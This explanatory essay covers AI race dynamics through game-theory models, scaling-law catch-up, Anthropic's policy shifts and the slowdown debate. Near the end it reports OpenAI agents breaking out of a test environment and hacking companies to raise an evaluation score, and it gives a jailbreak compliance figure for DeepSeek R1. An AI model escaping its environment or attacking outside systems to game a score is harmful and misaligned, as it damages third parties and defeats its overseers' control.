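| A slows down | A 50, B 50 | A 16, B 64 |
| A races | A 64, B 16 | A 40, B 40 |

A earns more by racing whether B slows down (64 against 50) or races (40 against 16). The same holds for B, so both race and earn 40 each, although each would earn 50 if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the leading AI companies, whose staff say that no company can slow down alone.

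### Cutting corners to win

Each company in the table has only two choices, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each team choose how careful to be. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and picks a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everybody, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

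If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, lowering s by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case lowering s adds ε to the risk of disaster. The expected gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at total safety if that number is above 1.

If all capabilities are public, the decisive quantity is Δ, the leader's margin over the second team. To overtake, the second team would have to set its safety Δ below the leader's, which would bring it s − Δ instead of the s(1 − e) it gets by losing. The leader can therefore raise its precautions to Δ/e before overtaking becomes worthwhile. In between is the case where each team knows only its own capability. With μ equal to 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

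| | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Here more teams, more enmity and more information all increase the danger, though there are some exceptions at other values of μ. A dependable scaling curve would raise the risk by making rivals' capabilities easier to estimate. But it would also lower the risk if computing power largely decided who wins, because μ would then be large and teams would gain little by skipping precautions. Doubling μ to 4 lowers the 42 percent in the top row to 23 percent.

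### When the table is the wrong model

The prisoner's dilemma depends on the 20 percent chance of disaster. If the chance is 50 percent, a company that races alone expects 40, less than the 50 it gets from a joint slowdown, so neither company gains by breaking the slowdown. But if the other company races, racing still brings more than slowing down (25 against 10). Joint slowdown and joint racing are then both stable, and each company races only if it expects the other to. Game theorists call this a trust game, and in this example the prisoner's dilemma becomes one when the risk passes 37.5 percent. If a second racer raised the risk from 50 to 90 percent, a company facing a racer would get 5 by racing and 10 by slowing down, so slowing down would be best whatever the other company did.

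Other models show the same progression. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which players choose between safe and unsafe development. If they must be always safe or always unsafe, only unsafe play is stable when the maximum risk of disaster is below about 52 percent. Both are stable between 52 and 92 percent, and only safe play is stable above that. These percentages depend on the payoffs the researchers chose, so they don't show where the real thresholds lie.

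Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply this reasoning to two states that could pause or race towards superintelligence. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team can lose no more from a disaster than it would have gained from success. Roussel and colleagues allow far larger losses, and find that a pause can serve each state's own interest once the harm from losing control is great enough. Racing is most tempting when the two states are nearly level. In some cases the leader prefers to pause while the laggard prefers to race, which a payoff table with two equal players can't represent. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15 percent chance of catastrophe from racing, based on surveys of researchers, and describe a stable pause as possible so far only under limited conditions.

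Their review of earlier work covers two other replies to *Racing to the Precipice*. Katzke and Futerman, and separately Young, argue that the race is a trust game because racing raises the risk of both war and loss of control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. If they are right, the company that races alone doesn't get its $80 billion, and the temptation to race shown in the table shrinks.

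Some models assume the dilemma from the start. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines each country's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The formula leaves out the possibility of a disaster, so a country that pauses alone can only lose. Anyone who thinks a disaster would also harm the winner has reason to reject the formula, and with it the conclusion that racing is inevitable.

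A slowdown can also fail because the companies don't want one. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A risk of disaster appears whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research. If profits grow 20 percent a year when both firms race, and 10 percent when both keep pace with safety research, racing earns more for both as long as the risk of disaster is below roughly 10 percent a year. The firms then face no dilemma, and trust between them wouldn't protect the people who would suffer from a disaster but earn none of the profit.

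Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion about information than Armstrong and colleagues do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival can respond. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and can't respond to one another, so knowing more only shows them how close the contest is. Fudenberg and Koh's model seems more realistic where rivals can watch and respond to each other for years.

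Most of these models have only two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between the United States and China, but acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may take part. If they do, an agreement between the two leaders would work only as long as they could stay ahead of the others.

### Why followers might catch up

Diminishing returns, which make larger models so expensive, also limit what a leader gains from them. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a leading developer with one that spends $1,000 on training every year. The leader also starts at $1,000 but increases its budget 3.57-fold a year. Hardware gets 1.4 times cheaper and methods 2.8 times more efficient each year for both. Their loss formula, with C for effective compute, is 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7, and $1,000 initially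 buys 10^20 operations. The gap in loss then develops as follows:

| Year | Leader's budget | Follower's budget | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | $1,000 | 0.12 |
| 3 | $45,000 | $1,000 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | $1,000 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | $1,000 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | $1,000 | 0.03 |

The gap peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks, although the leader's budget keeps growing. Both losses approach the same floor, which the leader nears first but can't go below. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that in the long run, having more capital may not be enough to keep a large advantage. On this account, the curve that investors cite as a reason to hurry also gives them reason to expect no permanent lead from hurrying.

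Even a small gap in loss can be detectable. They also calculate how much human text a perfect judge would need to tell, with 95 percent confidence, which of two models predicts it better. Their formula gives about 13 tokens at the widest gap, 30 after ten years and 79 after fifteen. People would need much more text, but a difference that shows within a paragraph could still matter to a customer.

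Gundlach and colleagues found mixed evidence from real models. The gap in exam scores between the best model at any price and the best one at 50 cents to $1 per million tokens had narrowed quickly. For models of a fixed size, the gap looked constant or even growing. They name two situations in which their conclusion may fail. Reinforcement learning can teach skills that aren't in human text, so the limit on how well that text can be predicted no longer limits what a model can do. And in direct contests, such as games, a small advantage can decide who wins.

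### What if the leader keeps its methods?

In the table above, the follower benefits fully from every improvement in training methods. If it got the cheaper hardware but none of the better methods, the gap after ten years would be 0.49 instead of 0.09. Automated research matters so much to the argument because a company whose AI finds better methods and keeps them secret could stay ahead much longer than the shape of the curve implies. Cunningham and colleagues' estimates, described earlier, suggest that the feedback between better AI and better methods isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it may be close.

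More chips alone would give the United States a modest lead. Anthropic cites an estimate that, with tighter restrictions, the country would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Effective compute at the leading companies has been growing about 15-fold a year, so an 11-fold advantage equals roughly 11 months of progress. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would also require better methods or a rival that slows down.

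The leaders haven't visibly pulled away. In January 2025, Amodei judged DeepSeek's model close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. In May 2026, Anthropic put the best American systems at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and in July Axios reported that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, were closing the gap. These estimates are too rough to show a trend, and Anthropic has a commercial and political interest in the subject. Anthropic attributes the small gap to loopholes in export controls and to distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. If Anthropic is right, followers have found cheap ways to obtain the leaders' methods, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, and the lead could grow once governments stopped both.

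The difference in ability between a leader and a follower can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, the rate reported for METR's latest chart, a follower seven months behind can complete tasks only about a quarter as long as the leader's.

### How companies and critics argue now

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The February 2026 version dropped that pledge. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the main justification was a collective action problem, since the overall risk depends on what every leading developer does. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

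Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement: tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the planned safeguards. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table of payoffs supports this reasoning if the risk is low, because a company that slows down alone gets the worst result. In a trust game, however, a promise to slow down if others do could change what the others choose, and giving up the pledge altogether loses that possible influence.

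By summer, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed "Pacing the Frontier", according to Fortune (2026). They ask the American government to back an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They don't call for a pause now, as The Decoder notes.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and wrote that companies must slow the improvement of their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on common limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Fudenberg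 and Koh's result on hidden progress supports that choice, because evaluators who can see unreleased models make it harder to cheat on a slowdown.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with Amodei, while President Trump said that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the dangers, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Fudenberg and Koh cite other critics who warn that government limits could mainly protect the companies already ahead.

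Anthropic wants both a slower frontier and a longer lead over China, which seem to conflict. It argues that a close race makes companies release models without enough testing, while a comfortable lead leaves room for caution. *Racing to the Precipice* gives this some support, since the leader's safety level in its model rises with the size of the lead. But that leader gains nothing from winning by a wider margin, whereas a real company can use a longer lead to win more customers or build its next AI model sooner.

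That doubt is central to *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organised in November 2026, the day before Anthropic sold shares to the public. It says that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI that could escape human control, "yet races to build it first", and is "not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week. The signatories include Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos.

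The statement also accuses Anthropic of having "quietly" weakened its safety pledges. The company published its reasons the day it changed the policy, but the announcement never mentions the old promise to pause. Warning about a danger while contributing to it isn't necessarily dishonest, because both players in a prisoner's dilemma do the same. The statement's stronger point is that Anthropic asks the public to trust its motives, and sincere motives don't change what the table predicts it will do.

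In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan question how much the race matters. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations. If they are right, a country that gets a capable model six months early gains less than one that learns to use it well. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence against the risks, and a country can improve its resilience without waiting for its rivals to agree.

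### Harms missing from the curve

A falling loss curve doesn't measure accidents, misuse or who ends up with power. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and a company could increase all three while its models improve exactly as the curve predicts. Tests that Anthropic cites show that a capable model can be far from safe. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested.

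Test scores can even go up because of an accident. The OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment in July and hacked at least two companies were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios. If they had succeeded unnoticed, the break-out would have appeared as progress on a chart of scores.

How concentrated power becomes depends on the gap between leaders and followers, which a single model's loss doesn't measure. A wide gap gives a few companies or governments abilities that nobody else has, while a narrow one spreads those abilities, which Gundlach and colleagues warn could include help with designing biological weapons. If the gap is narrow, rules that apply only to the largest training runs would miss many dangerous models. European regulators focus on models trained with more than 10^25 operations. If methods improve 2.8-fold a year, a developer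 can match one of those models a little over two years later with a tenth of the compute.
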